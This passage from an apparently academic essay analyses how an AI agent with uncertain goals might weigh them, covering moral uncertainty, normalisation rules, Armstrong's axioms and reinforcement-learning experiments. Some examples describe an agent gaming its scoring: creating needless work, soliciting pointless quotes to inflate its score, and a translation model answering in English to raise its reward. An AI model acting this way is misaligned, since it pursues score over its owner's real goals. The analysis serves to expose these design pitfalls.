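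On Hedden's case, they recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. That possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value until physicists had done the calculations. But that was no reason to think the destruction of the planet would be less bad if Teller was right.

These replies convincingly answer the claim that comparisons are never possible. They help less with theories that have nothing in common, and a count of chairs has nothing in common with a count of tables. A sceptic could say that no number of finished tables under one instruction is worth a finished chair under the other. Even if the sceptic is right that no scale is correct, the designer has to choose one, because the agent still has a hundred hours to divide. If the instructions are equally likely and it spends 50 hours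 on each, it acts as though a table were worth one chair. If it prepares for neither, the owner loses out under both.

### Judgements that the theories share

The philosophers Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli suggested looking for two options whose difference in value is the same on both theories. We can use that difference as a common unit. For the two utilitarians, it could be the difference in value between saving a human life and not saving it.

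In the workshop, suppose the owner's two goals cover injuries to apprentices as well as furniture. An injury is as bad as losing 50 chairs under the chair instruction, and as bad as losing 20 tables under the table instruction. If an injury is equally bad whatever the owner wants made, 20 tables are worth 50 chairs, so a table counts for 2.5 chairs. With equally likely instructions and the square-root returns used earlier, the agent then spends 86 hours preparing for tables and 14 preparing for chairs.

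The difficulty is that two goals may share more than one judgement. If a late delivery is as bad as losing 6 chairs under one instruction and as bad as losing 3 tables under the other, this makes one table worth 2 chairs, and the agent spends 80 hours on tables.

MacAskill and colleagues show that the same thing happens with Sepielli's precise version of the proposal. If the gap between options A and B, divided by the gap between B and C, is the same on two theories, Sepielli treated each gap as equal in size across the theories. Suppose Annie and Betty are both 16, and each will live nine more years if we save her. Saving the second adds as much value as saving the first on both theories, so the ratio is 1 on both. For a utilitarian, each rescue is worth 25 − 16 = 9. For a prioritarian who takes the square root of each person's years of life, it is worth √25 − √16 = 1. One prioritarian unit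 therefore equals nine utilitarian units. But if Annie and Betty are 64, each rescue is worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units. Sepielli has since withdrawn this version.

Christian Tarsney's account avoids the contradiction by treating shared values as equal only by default. Someone who thinks beauty matters more on one theory than on another must have a belief that explains the difference. The designer might explain the two rates in the workshop by saying that restaurants order the tables and can't open without them. A late delivery is then worse under the table instruction, and the injury remains the better common unit. More generally, Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, bases comparisons on the content of theories, which includes both their values and the claims that justify those values.

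The main objection to Tarsney is that a sceptic won't accept his default that a shared value has the same weight on both theories. MacAskill and colleagues argue that he requires people to believe this already, when the question was why they should. This is less of a problem for the designer, who can ask the owner whether an injury matters equally under both instructions.

If two goals share nothing, it may be possible to compare them through a third. *Moral Uncertainty* describes Abel, who isn't sure whether only pleasure has value, only artistic and scientific accomplishment, or both. He is sure how they would trade off if both had value, and he uses that rate to compare the first two theories. The workshop's owner might place a mixed order, in which one table can replace two chairs. If a chair is worth as much in a mixed order as in an order for chairs alone, and likewise for tables, the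 relative scale is 2. Asking about mixed orders is a good way to question an owner, because people often make trade-offs within one order. But it gives the wrong answer if, say, the owner asks only for chairs when chairs are urgent. It also gives no answer for someone like Beth, also in the book, who is certain that pleasure and accomplishment would be incomparable even if both had value.

### A universal scale of value

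MacAskill and colleagues think that comparisons between moral theories are true because of a scale that exists independently of any theory. They draw on a debate about quantities such as mass. Comparativists think the basic facts about mass are relations, such as one object being heavier than another, while absolutists think each object has its own mass and the relations follow from these. Only absolutists can make sense of a world exactly like ours except that everything is twice as massive. If options have choiceworthiness in the way that absolutists think objects have mass, then one theory can put twice as much at stake as another in every choice, even though the two theories rank all options and gambles identically. They call the first theory an amplified version of the second.

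The best argument for this view is that people seem able to believe in amplified theories. Sophie, for example, used to think that her family's welfare mattered more than that of strangers, and now thinks that everyone's matters equally. She might have decided that family ties add no value, so her family matters less than she thought, or that everyone is in effect her family, so strangers matter more than she thought. Both changes lead to the same ranking of actions, but the second puts more at stake, so it influences her choices more if she also gives some credence to a non-utilitarian theory.

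On this account, comparing utilitarianism with a rights-based theory means deciding how to divide credence among the amplified versions of each. MacAskill and colleagues would decide this with the usual methods of ethics, such as intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments. The account's weak point in practice is that a person with no intuition about the comparison learns only that a correct answer exists.

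Tarsney has raised two other objections. The first is that someone might have credence in moral theories that don't involve intrinsic quantities of choiceworthiness. MacAskill and colleagues accept that such theories may not be comparable with the rest. The second objection imagines two people with the same beliefs, except that one considers amplified versions of all the other's theories, and asks how anyone could know which set of beliefs they have. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this is settled by the quantities of choiceworthiness that exist in the actual world. The question hardly matters for decisions, because multiplying every scale by the same number doesn't change any choice.

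The workshop may have an external scale that is easier to measure. If the owner wants furniture only to sell it, and earns £20 on a chair and £30 on a table, a table counts for 1.5 chairs and the agent should spend 69 hours on tables. Both component goals are then means to profit, and the designer can measure how much each contributes. If the owner instead wants chairs for a school and tables for a hospital, these earnings no longer determine the scale. An absolutist would say that there is still a correct scale, but the designer has no way to measure it.

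### Comparisons constructed from decisions

Suppose someone with 10% credence in one theory and 90% in another ought to follow the first. If they should maximise expected choiceworthiness, at least nine times as much must be at stake on the first theory. Ross suggested that comparisons between theories are true because of facts about what people should do when uncertain. *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons* (Riedener, 2019) defends an account of this kind, on which comparisons depend on facts about morally uncertain agents.

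This approach is attractive because it needs no independent scale of value. A person can fix the comparison using cases where they are confident about what to do, and then apply it to harder cases. MacAskill and colleagues object that this "puts the cart before the horse". Most people think that Kate should give some money away, but they think so because they already believe that much more is at stake on Singer's view. The judgement about what to do can't be what makes the comparison true if the comparison explains the judgement.

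This objection matters less in the workshop, where the owner may never have compared chairs with tables before the designer asks. The designer can ask how the owner would divide the hundred hours if a coin flip decided the instruction, then calculate the scale from the answer. As before, an answer of 60 hours on chairs and 40 on tables implies that a chair is worth about 1.22 tables.

That answer also implies how the owner should divide the hours at other odds. If chairs become three times as likely as tables, the same scale gives chairs 93 hours. The owner may say that 80 would be enough, but 80 hours at those odds implies that a chair is worth only two-thirds of a table. The designer should then show the owner both answers and ask which to change. If the owner still wants to keep both after thinking it over, no relative scale represents the owner's preferences under the square-root assumption.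 The designer may have misjudged how quickly further preparation loses its value, or the owner may not reason as a maximiser of expected utility would.

### Uncertainty without theories

Jennifer Rose Carr proposed in 2020 that people could maximise expected value without comparing moral theories by dividing their credence among narrower hypotheses about value instead. This is appealing because few people are torn between two complete moral systems. But Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, argues that comparisons between these hypotheses need justification too, so Carr's method doesn't avoid the problem. Aboodi thinks the method can still be used in practice.

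The problem can return in the workshop. Suppose the designer stops treating chairs and tables as competing goals and just asks what a table is worth. The designer thinks a table is equally likely to be worth one chair or four, and averages the two.

| Held fixed on both hypotheses | Average value of the other item | Chairs per table | Hours on chairs / tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chair counts as 1 | A table counts as 2.5 | 2.5 | 14 / 86 |
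| A table counts as 1 | A chair counts as 0.625 | 1.6 | 28 / 72 |

Both rows use the same hypotheses and probabilities. They differ in whether tables are worth more or chairs are worth less on the second hypothesis than on the first. Sophie faced the same question about her family and strangers.

To settle it, the designer has to find something that has the same value on both hypotheses. The first row is correct if the owner is sure what a chair is worth and doubtful only about tables, and the second is correct if the doubt is about chairs. So Carr's approach can make the question smaller and easier to answer, but the designer still needs a common unit.

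### Where the comparison with moral theories fails

Kate hopes to discover the correct scale. If MacAskill and colleagues are right, she could be mistaken about how much more is at stake on Singer's view even after careful thought. In the workshop, the designer can choose the scale without having to discover a fact of this kind. If the designer sets a table equal to two chairs, the owner may dislike the results and ask for a different number, but the designer hasn't made a factual mistake. A constructed scale therefore works well for designing an agent, even though it is open to a serious objection as an account of moral truth.

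The workshop's scale stops mattering once the instruction arrives, but Kate may never learn which moral theory is true. She has to spend her money while uncertain, so how she compares the theories' scales affects what she finally does as well as how she prepares.

For offsets, the most important difference is that the agent may be able to cause an instruction, whereas Kate can't make Singer's view true. If her credences are the same whichever option she considers, the offsets cancel, as they do for an agent that can't reach its owner. She then only needs to compare differences in value across theories, and doesn't need to know whether the best option on one theory is better than the best option on another. The workshop agent does need to make that comparison between its goals when it decides whether to ring the owner, because the call changes which goal will count. Kate could avoid reading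 Singer in the hope of staying unconvinced, but this wouldn't change what she owes to the poor. An account of intertheoretic comparison can therefore help with the scales and still leave the offsets unsettled.

### Credences that depend on the option

Offsets matter again under moral uncertainty if the credences change with the option. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that an artificial agent should adjust its credences to its circumstances. For instance, a robot with little computing power might give less weight to a theory that requires long calculations. They let the adjustment differ between actions, because a theory may be easy to apply to one action and hard to apply to another.

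In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either a store of insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. The country is under a blockade, and if it continues, the insulin could save many diabetics. The robot has 60% credence in act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its consequences, and 40% in two-level utilitarianism, which follows moral rules where they apply and calculates consequences where they don't.

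Calculation is unreliable on such a small robot, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the credence in any calculated judgement by 0.1. They don't change the credence in judgements based on rules. They then rescale all the credences to sum to 1. In the left room, both theories rely on calculation, so the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. In the right room, two-level utilitarianism can use the rule that lives should be saved wherever possible, so its credence rises to 0.87.

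| | Credence, left room | Value, left room | Credence, right room | Value, right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories rank the left room higher, yet the robot goes to the right. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the overall ranking to place one option above another whenever every theory does.

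Szabo and Modgil prove that the problem can arise whenever a method of adjusting credences and a method of combining theories meet two conditions. First, some context can turn the starting credences into any others, separately for each action. Second, if an option's value on one theory is higher than a rival's value on another, some set of credences makes that option win. Multiplying the credences by context factors meets the first condition, as does a more cautious method that uses the smallest factor. Maximising expected choiceworthiness meets the second.

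The robot's choice comes from the same gap that makes the workshop agent ring its owner. At the original credences, the right room has an expected value of only 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Choosing it moves about 0.47 of credence from act utilitarianism to two-level utilitarianism, which values the right room 3 units higher than act utilitarianism does. This adds about 1.41, for a total of 2.61. The choice depends on an offset, because subtracting 3 from both values on the two-level theory leaves that theory's judgements unchanged but makes the left room win by 1 to 0. The workshop agent made a similar choice when it gave up a chair and a table to change the owner's request.

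Szabo and Modgil don't regard the violation as a defect. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when we combine the groups. As they tell it, each department at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted women at a higher rate than men, but men had the higher rate overall because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The comparison explains how the reversal can happen, but it doesn't show that the robot chooses well. At Berkeley, the overall rates were misleading, and we can see this from the rates for each department. By the same reasoning, we should be suspicious of the combined score because the theories all rank the left room higher.

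Szabo and Modgil are right that the robot should doubt its forecast about the blockade, but it can account for that doubt by lowering the value of the insulin instead of its credence in a theory. Suppose the doubt takes 2 units off the left room under both theories. The left room is then worth −1 and the right room 0 under act utilitarianism, and they are worth 2 and 3 under two-level utilitarianism. Both theories now favour the patient, and so does the total weighted by the original credences.

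Weights can vary with the situation without breaking unanimity, as long as they are the same for every option the agent compares. If every theory ranks A above B, any average with shared positive weights does too. A designer could therefore give the workshop agent different reference weights on different days, but must be careful if the agent can affect what kind of day it is.

Suppose the weights on chairs and tables are 1/2 each on quiet days, and 0.9 and 0.1 on busy days. The workshop could finish 10 chairs or 6 tables, so the common total on a quiet day is 8. The agent could make the day busy by creating needless work, which would cut its output to 9 chairs or 5.4 tables. If the plan is scored with the busy-day weights, the total rises to 8.64, so the agent creates the work even though this leaves less furniture under either instruction. If the plan is scored with the quiet-day weights,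 the total falls to 7.2, and the agent leaves the day as it is.

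## Setting the scales by a normalisation rule

If an owner has no opinion about how many chairs a table is worth, the designer can set the scales with a normalisation rule, which is a formula that calculates each goal's scale from that goal's values over the available options. The choice of unit then cancels out, so it doesn't matter whether the designer counts tables or table legs.

### Three rules and what they equalise

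As before, m_i(x) is the attainable utility under instruction i once the agent has taken option x. The maximum, minimum and mean below are those of m_i(x) over all the options on the designer's list, and σ_i is the standard deviation over the same options (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean).

| Rule | Scale of goal i | What becomes equal for every goal |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 / (max m_i − min m_i) | The distance from the worst option to the best |
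| Mean-to-maximum | 1 / (max m_i − mean m_i) | The distance from an average option to the best |
| Variance | 1 / σ_i | The typical spread of the options |

Armstrong's *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets the first two rules in terms of how much utility someone would give up to take over the decisions. Suppose a nemesis who wants as few chairs as possible controls the workshop. To take over, a chair-maker would give up at most the range of the chair goal in utility elsewhere. The range rule makes this maximum the same for every goal. The mean-to-maximum rule does the same when the person being replaced picks options at random. Variance doesn't fit this interpretation because it depends on the squares of utilities.

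In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong finds the mean-to-maximum rule most appealing because he sees an agent's job as moving the outcome from random to best. He sees less reason to care about the worst option, and worries that the range rule invites extortion. In the workshop, a credible threat to burn every table would widen the range of the table goal and so make each table count for less, even if nobody carried out the threat.

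### A timber order that depends on the rule

Suppose the agent must order one load of timber tonight and can't change the order after the owner speaks. Load P is enough for one chair. Loads Q and R come from different merchants, and each is enough for one table. Load S is firewood.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs, if the owner asks for chairs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tables, if the owner asks for tables | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

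The chair instruction has probability 0.48, so P is worth 0.48·a_C to the agent, and Q and R are each worth 0.52·a_T.

Both goals have a range of 1, so the range rule sets both scales to 1. The chair values average 0.25 and the table values average 0.5, so the mean-to-maximum rule sets the scales to 1/0.75 and 1/0.5. The variance of the chair values is (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4 = 0.1875 and the variance of the table values is 0.25, so the standard deviations are 0.433 and 0.5.

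| Rule | Chair scale | Table scale | Value of P | Value of Q or R | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | Q or R |
| Mean-to-maximum | 1.33 | 2 | 0.64 | 1.04 | Q or R |
| Variance | 2.31 | 2 | 1.11 | 1.04 | P |
| Variance, with a duplicate of P | 2.04 | 2.04 | 0.98 | 1.06 | Q or R |

In the last row, another merchant offers the same chair timber as P. Two of the five loads now suit chairs and two suit tables, so both variances are 0.24 and the scales are equal. The extra offer of chair timber therefore makes the agent switch to table timber.

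The original list already contained a duplicate, since Q and R are worth the same under both instructions. Without R, all three rules would give chairs and tables equal scales. Adding R raises the relative scale of tables by half under the mean-to-maximum rule and lowers it by 13% under the variance rule. The agent then switches to chair timber when the probability of chairs passes 0.5 under the range rule, 0.6 under the mean-to-maximum rule and 0.46 under the variance rule.

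### The argument for variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) defend the variance rule in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They start from a principle of equal say, under which moral theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions.

They first test the rules on examples. Suppose someone has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. Under the range rule, telling a lie is as bad on the first theory as causing all that agony is on the second. This person therefore shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door to save their family, even if their credence in the ban were only 0.000001%. The range rule gives too much weight to theories that rate nearly all options as either fine or terrible.

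The mean-to-maximum rule does badly with a theory and its mirror image, because it gives them different scales. Suppose that nine out of ten options are worth 1 on the first theory and the tenth is worth 0, and that these values are swapped on the second. The distance from the mean to the maximum is 0.1 on the first theory and 0.9 on the second, so the first gets nine times the scale of the second. The standard deviation is 0.3 on both, so normalising by standard deviation would give them the same scale.

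Cotton-Barratt and colleagues then give two formal arguments. In the first, they note that a theory which values all options equally has no influence, and they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such theory. In the timber example, the chair values are the point (1, 0, 0, 0), and the nearest uniform point is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), at a straight-line distance of 0.87. For tables the distance is 1. With a fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so making it equal for every theory gives the variance rule.

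The result depends on how one measures distance. The same argument supports the range rule if distance means the largest difference on any single option, but if it means the sum of the differences, the argument supports a rule that equalises the average distance from the median option. That rule would make a chair count for two tables in the timber example. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues grant that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right measure. The argument gives no support to the mean-to-maximum rule, but it doesn't rule out the range rule.

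Their other argument borrows the idea of voting power. Suppose we know nothing about how credence is spread over the other theories, and we add a tiny amount of credence in one theory. The chance that this reverses the choice between options A and B is proportional to the difference in value that the theory assigns to them. If equal say means an equal chance of changing the decision, the right rule equalises the average difference between pairs of options. But some reversals also gain more value than others by the theory's standards, and the gain is that same difference. The chance multiplied by the gain is therefore proportional to the squared difference, and the average squared difference over all pairs is twice the variance.

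The proof assumes that relabelling the options doesn't affect which ones the other theories are likely to favour, and that almost no pattern of preferences among those theories is ruled out in advance. It also assumes some technical conditions, and that the chance of one option being available doesn't depend on which others are. These assumptions fit a workshop poorly. The designer knows exactly which instructions might come and how likely each is, so there is no need to average over every conceivable rival goal. Options also become available in groups, since buying a lathe makes many plans possible at once.

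Another, more basic objection, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss, is that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. On this view, if a theory implies that little is at stake, we should represent it that way. They disagree with each other about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare, but they still think equal say is useful for limiting the influence of theories that have tiny credence but claim enormous stakes, and for theories that can't otherwise be compared.

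The objection is stronger in the workshop, where there is no duty to treat the goals fairly. Suppose the agent must choose tonight between an order that allows 10.01 chairs or no tables and one that allows 10 chairs or six tables. With only two options, all three rules make a hundredth of a chair count for as much as six tables. If chairs are slightly more likely to be requested than tables, the agent chooses the first order and gives up the six tables.

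### One decision at a time, or all of them together

A narrow rule sets the scales separately for each decision, as in the example of the hundredth of a chair. A broad rule uses the average range or variance over all decisions the agent might face, weighted by how likely each is. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer broad rules because they allow a decision to have high stakes under one theory and low stakes under another.

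Narrow rules can also lead an agent in circles. Suppose the owner might ask for chairs, tables or stools, and the agent can sign one of three supply contracts:

| Instruction | Probability | Contract A | Contract B | Contract C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Tables | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Stools | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When there are only two contracts to choose from, any narrow rule gives every goal the same difference in utility between its better and worse contracts, so the agent prefers the contract that is better under goals with more total probability. It prefers B to A by 0.7 to 0.3, C to B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A to C by 0.6 to 0.4. If someone offered to swap its A for B, then B for C, then C for A, the agent would pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the contract it started with.

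A broad rule avoids the circle but is harder to apply, because the designer has to know roughly how each option compares with every option the agent might ever have. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, and that finding a usable procedure is a separate question. But a designer needs a usable procedure, because the agent needs actual numbers.

### Armstrong's axioms

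Armstrong worked on the same problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, but he approached it through axioms. Under his axioms, two goals that agree about every available option should be interchangeable, and small changes in the goals' probabilities should change the combined goal only slightly. Each goal's scale should depend on that goal alone. Relabelling the options should make no difference, which he calls symmetry.

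All three rules meet these conditions, so Armstrong added tests that separate them:

| A change that should make no difference to a goal's scale | Range | Mean-to-maximum | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the goal, so that best becomes worst | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Adding a duplicate of an option | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Giving the agent information that no goal cares about | Passes | Passes | Fails |

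The failure over irrelevant information is easy to miss. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to be dry or wet, and the agent can save one chair by varnishing it if the day is dry, or one table by gluing it if the day is wet. If the options are complete policies, such as "varnish if dry, don't glue if wet", each goal has an expected value of 0 under half the policies and 1/2 under the other half, so the variances are equal.

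Now suppose that on wet days an invoice arrives in blue or black ink with equal probability. This adds policies such as "glue only if the ink is blue", which save a quarter of a table on average. The variance of the table values halves, so the table scale rises by 41%. With a hundred equally likely shades of ink, the table scale would be ten times as large as without the invoice. Armstrong considers this a big worry, because the designer can't set aside facts that don't matter to any goal. One remedy, used in the broad version that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer, is to measure the variance within each day's decision and then average, so that the ink colour has no effect. The ink doesn't affect the range rule or the mean-to-maximum rule.

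Armstrong also wanted his rules to satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the agent's preference between A and B not depend on whether C is available. He found that this conflicts with symmetry, as the supply contracts illustrate. If only A and B are available, symmetry requires the rule to give equal weight to a goal that prefers A and one that prefers B, so the agent must prefer B. The same reasoning makes it prefer C to B and A to C. Under independence, adding the third contract can't change any of these preferences, so the agent would have to hold all three at once, which no utility function can represent.

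One of Armstrong's readers would rather give up symmetry than independence, because real options aren't interchangeable labels. Some listed options can't happen, and including them can distort the scales. Suppose the designer of the timber example also lists a load big enough for ten tables, which no merchant can deliver. The table range becomes 10, so the range rule cuts the table scale to 0.1. Table timber is then worth 0.052, and the agent orders P. It also orders P under the mean-to-maximum rule. Listing an impossible disaster for tables would have a similar effect under the range rule.

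Armstrong's own version partly answers this, because it takes the maximum and minimum over policies that the agent can follow. But the designer still has to know which policies those are. The same reader noticed an argument on the other side: if the scales change when an option turns out to be impossible, a plan made before that discovery may be worse for every goal than another plan would have been.

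Another reader proposed giving an extra dollar the same value under every goal, so that remote possibilities have less influence on the scales. In the workshop, an extra hour could replace the dollar. The reader then found a flaw. When a goal receives less, each extra unit adds more value under that goal, so the rule lowers its scale and it receives even less. Suppose the hundred-hour workshop starts with an even split, chairs have probability 0.6, and the designer recalculates the scales after each new division. The agent moves to 69 hours on chairs, then 84, then 92, and eventually leaves nothing for tables.

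### When the designer applies the rule

Armstrong gives an example of two goals that mature at different times. The first can be worth 0 or 1 depending on what happens within a day, and after that nothing can change it by more than 10⁻¹⁰. The second is worth 1 if a person does the same action every day for ten years, and 0 otherwise. Today both have a range of 1, so the range rule gives them equal scales. Two days from now, the first goal's range is at most 10⁻¹⁰, while the second's is still 1 if the person has kept up the daily action. If the rule were applied then, a change of 10⁻¹⁰ in the first goal would count as much as the whole ten-year project.

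Armstrong's answer is to normalise only once. A critic replied that we would almost certainly regret this later, which suggests a flaw in the method. Armstrong thinks any rule based on future expected values would lead to the same regret, and that using an idealised moment in the past would still require choosing that moment.

The same critic raised the problem of later news in a comment on *Best utility normalisation method to date?*. Suppose someone normalises total utilitarianism while unsure how big the universe is. If they later learn that it is larger than expected, they will put almost all their effort into that theory, and if they learn that it is smaller, they will put in almost none. A workshop that fixes its scales when it expects to make ten tables will have a similar problem if it gets machines that can make a thousand.

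The scale also depends on what the agent can do. If a new saw doubles the number of chairs the workshop could make, the range rule halves the value of each chair. This is a strange result if the owner bought the saw because chairs were important.

Normalising once doesn't stop the agent from influencing which instruction it gets, either. Suppose the workshop can finish up to 10 chairs or up to 6 tables. The range rule gives a scale of 1/10 for chairs and 1/6 for tables, so with no offsets the best result under each instruction is worth 1.

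| What has happened | Chairs attainable | Chair branch | Table branch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The chair saw breaks | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Extra chair timber arrives | 15 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Recalculating the range after the saw breaks would double the chair scale and close the gap. But an agent that expects this loses nothing when the saw breaks, because its best attainable result is always worth 1, so it has no reason to look after the saw or prepare for either instruction. Compensation is a better way to close the gap because it changes only the offset.

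With the other rules, the gap may not start at zero. The variance rule is commonly used with offsets that set each goal's average to zero. With those offsets, if the owner in the timber example spoke before the agent had to order, the best chair result would be worth 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and the best table result 1, so the agent would have a reason to steer toward chairs from the start.

### Trolley problems in a grid world

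Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tested the variance rule on agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. The agents moved around small grids based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless someone intervenes. The agent could divert the trolley onto a track with one person. Other versions added a large man the agent could push in front of the trolley, a guard the agent had to lie to before it could reach the man, or a button that harms a great many people. The agents divided their credence between utilitarianism, which counted everyone harmed, and a deontological theory, which counted only harm caused by the agent.

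As a baseline, Ecoffet and Lehman added the two theories' values, weighted by credence. Multiplying the deontological values by ten changed what the agent did. They then compared two voting methods. In Nash voting, each theory is a separate learner with a fixed budget of votes to spend for or against actions. In variance voting, each theory's votes are its values divided by their standard deviation, averaged over the situations the agent meets. Rescaling the deontological values did not change the agent's behaviour under variance voting.

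In the basic problem, Nash voting always gave the decision to the theory with more credence, however many people (X) were on the track, because each theory always used its whole budget. Under variance voting, the agent became more willing to divert the trolley as X rose. A narrow variance rule couldn't have produced this change, since with two options it gives both theories an equal vote whatever X is.

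Another version offered a compromise:

| | Push the large man | Divert to a track with two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian value | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological value | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Under Nash voting, the agent pushed the man or did nothing, apart from minor training artefacts. Under variance voting, it diverted the trolley when the two theories had similar credence.

Variance voting did worse when Ecoffet and Lehman added the harmful button, which was worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology. The agent never pressed the button, but in many cases it stopped diverting the trolley. The button greatly increases the spread of the utilitarian values, so it shrinks the utilitarian vote on everything else. In a simplified version with a single choice and X spread evenly between 1 and 10, the agent diverts the trolley from ten people if its credence in utilitarianism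 is above 37%. Adding the button raises this threshold to 78%. The button had no such effect under Nash voting.

Removing options that every theory dislikes would fix this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that the button would have to be put back as soon as the agent had even slight credence in a theory that favoured it.

The version with the guard exposed a problem with using Q-learning here. This common training method estimates each theory's values as if that theory will control every later action. Utilitarianism therefore voted to lie to the guard in order to push the man, then lost the vote on pushing him. The lie made the outcome worse on the deontological theory and no better on the utilitarian one. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided this by training each theory's value estimates to reflect what the agent would actually do next. The workshop agent has less of this problem, because the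 goal that matches the instruction controls every action after the owner speaks.

Variance voting may also fail to settle on a policy, because the variances depend on which situations the agent meets, and therefore on its own choices. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a case in which going left produces variances that favour going right, and vice versa. They suggest that an agent able to choose at random might settle on choosing each direction with equal probability.

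These are small demonstrations. Each result comes from one training run, and for the unstable runs Ecoffet and Lehman picked the picture they judged closest to equilibrium. The harm done by the button follows from arithmetic, so it doesn't depend much on training quality. The results for Nash voting are less certain because training was often unstable.

More recent work uses the variance rule to train language models. GRPO, described earlier, adds up a model's rewards before dividing by their standard deviation, so the reward with the widest spread has the most influence. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) instead divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them. The paper reports training models to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With ordinary GRPO, a Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67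 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and in one example it avoided difficult Japanese by answering in English. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's only 36% of the time. With separate normalisation, accuracy was 0.66, readability was 0.69, and the judge preferred the trained model's translations 69% of the time.

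This is good evidence that separate normalisation can stop one reward from crowding out another. But Ichihara and colleagues' rule is narrow, because it calculates the standard deviations separately for each prompt. If all the answers to some prompt are almost equally accurate, the tiny differences in their accuracy count for as much as large differences do for other prompts.

### What the designer still has to choose

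A normalisation rule replaces the question of how many chairs a table is worth with questions about which options to list, how much weight to give each, and when to do the calculation. These questions can be easier to answer, but the answers affect the scale just as much.

The list should contain things the agent could really do. The designer can test the list by deleting the most extreme option for each goal and recalculating. If the agent's ranking changes, the scale depends on the deleted option, and the designer should check that this option is possible. For a broad rule, the list must cover the decisions the agent will face over its working life, so a designer who expects the workshop to buy a lathe should include what it could make with one.

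Weights matter for the mean-to-maximum and variance rules because both use averages. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong doubts his favourite rule because a "random policy" isn't well defined. In the timber example, the variances return to their original values if P and its duplicate get a weight of 1/8 each and the other three loads get 1/4 each. The agent then orders chair timber again. This works only if somebody has noticed that the two loads are the same.

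One of Armstrong's readers suggested giving weight only to options that some goal would choose, in proportion to that goal's probability. Firewood then gets no weight, and neither does a button that nobody would press. In the timber example, the chair values are 1 with weight 0.48 and the table values are 1 with weight 0.52, so the two variances are equal and the agent orders table timber. These weights suit a designer who mainly worries about terrible options that no goal favours, but they don't help with a wonderful option that can't happen, because some goal would choose it.

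Recalculating as the agent works has a serious drawback if the agent's actions affect the list. Suppose the designer reapplies the variance rule whenever a merchant sends a quote, and scores the agent on the new scale. With the original four loads, the agent's best order is worth 1.11. If the agent collects 96 more quotes for firewood, almost all the chair values are zero and their standard deviation falls to about 0.1. The same order is then worth 4.82, so the agent would spend its evening asking for quotes.

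*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a related problem in training language models. While a model is changing quickly, the means and standard deviations of its rewards change too, which can make training oscillate. The paper's remedy is to estimate them once at the start and keep them fixed. A designer can do the same for the workshop by calculating the scales before the agent starts, from a list the agent can't alter, and treating them as constants. If the workshop later changes a lot, the designer should ask the owner whether a table is still worth the same number of chairs before recalculating the scales.

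## Designs that avoid a common scale

A normalisation rule still gives each goal a scale. Other designs try to do without one by using a bargaining rule between goals, leaving some outcomes unranked, or putting one goal strictly before another. These designs remove some of the constants in U. But the workshop still has to divide its hundred hours, so some other choice has to determine the split in place of the missing constants.

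### Bargaining between goals

Imagine that each goal has a representative, and the two negotiate over the hours. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for such negotiations. We first fix the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree, and then choose the plan that maximises the product of their gains over it. If d_i is the disagreement value of goal i, this Nash product is

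(m_C(x) − d_C) × (m_T(x) − d_T).

Suppose the workshop prepares nothing if there is no agreement, so both disagreement values are 0. The product is then √h_C × √h_T, which is largest when the hours are split 50/50. Including the scales multiplies the product by a_C·a_T for every plan, so the best plan stays the same. A designer who counts table legs instead of tables gets the same split. Offsets also have no effect, because adding a constant to a goal changes its attainable utility and its disagreement value by the same amount.

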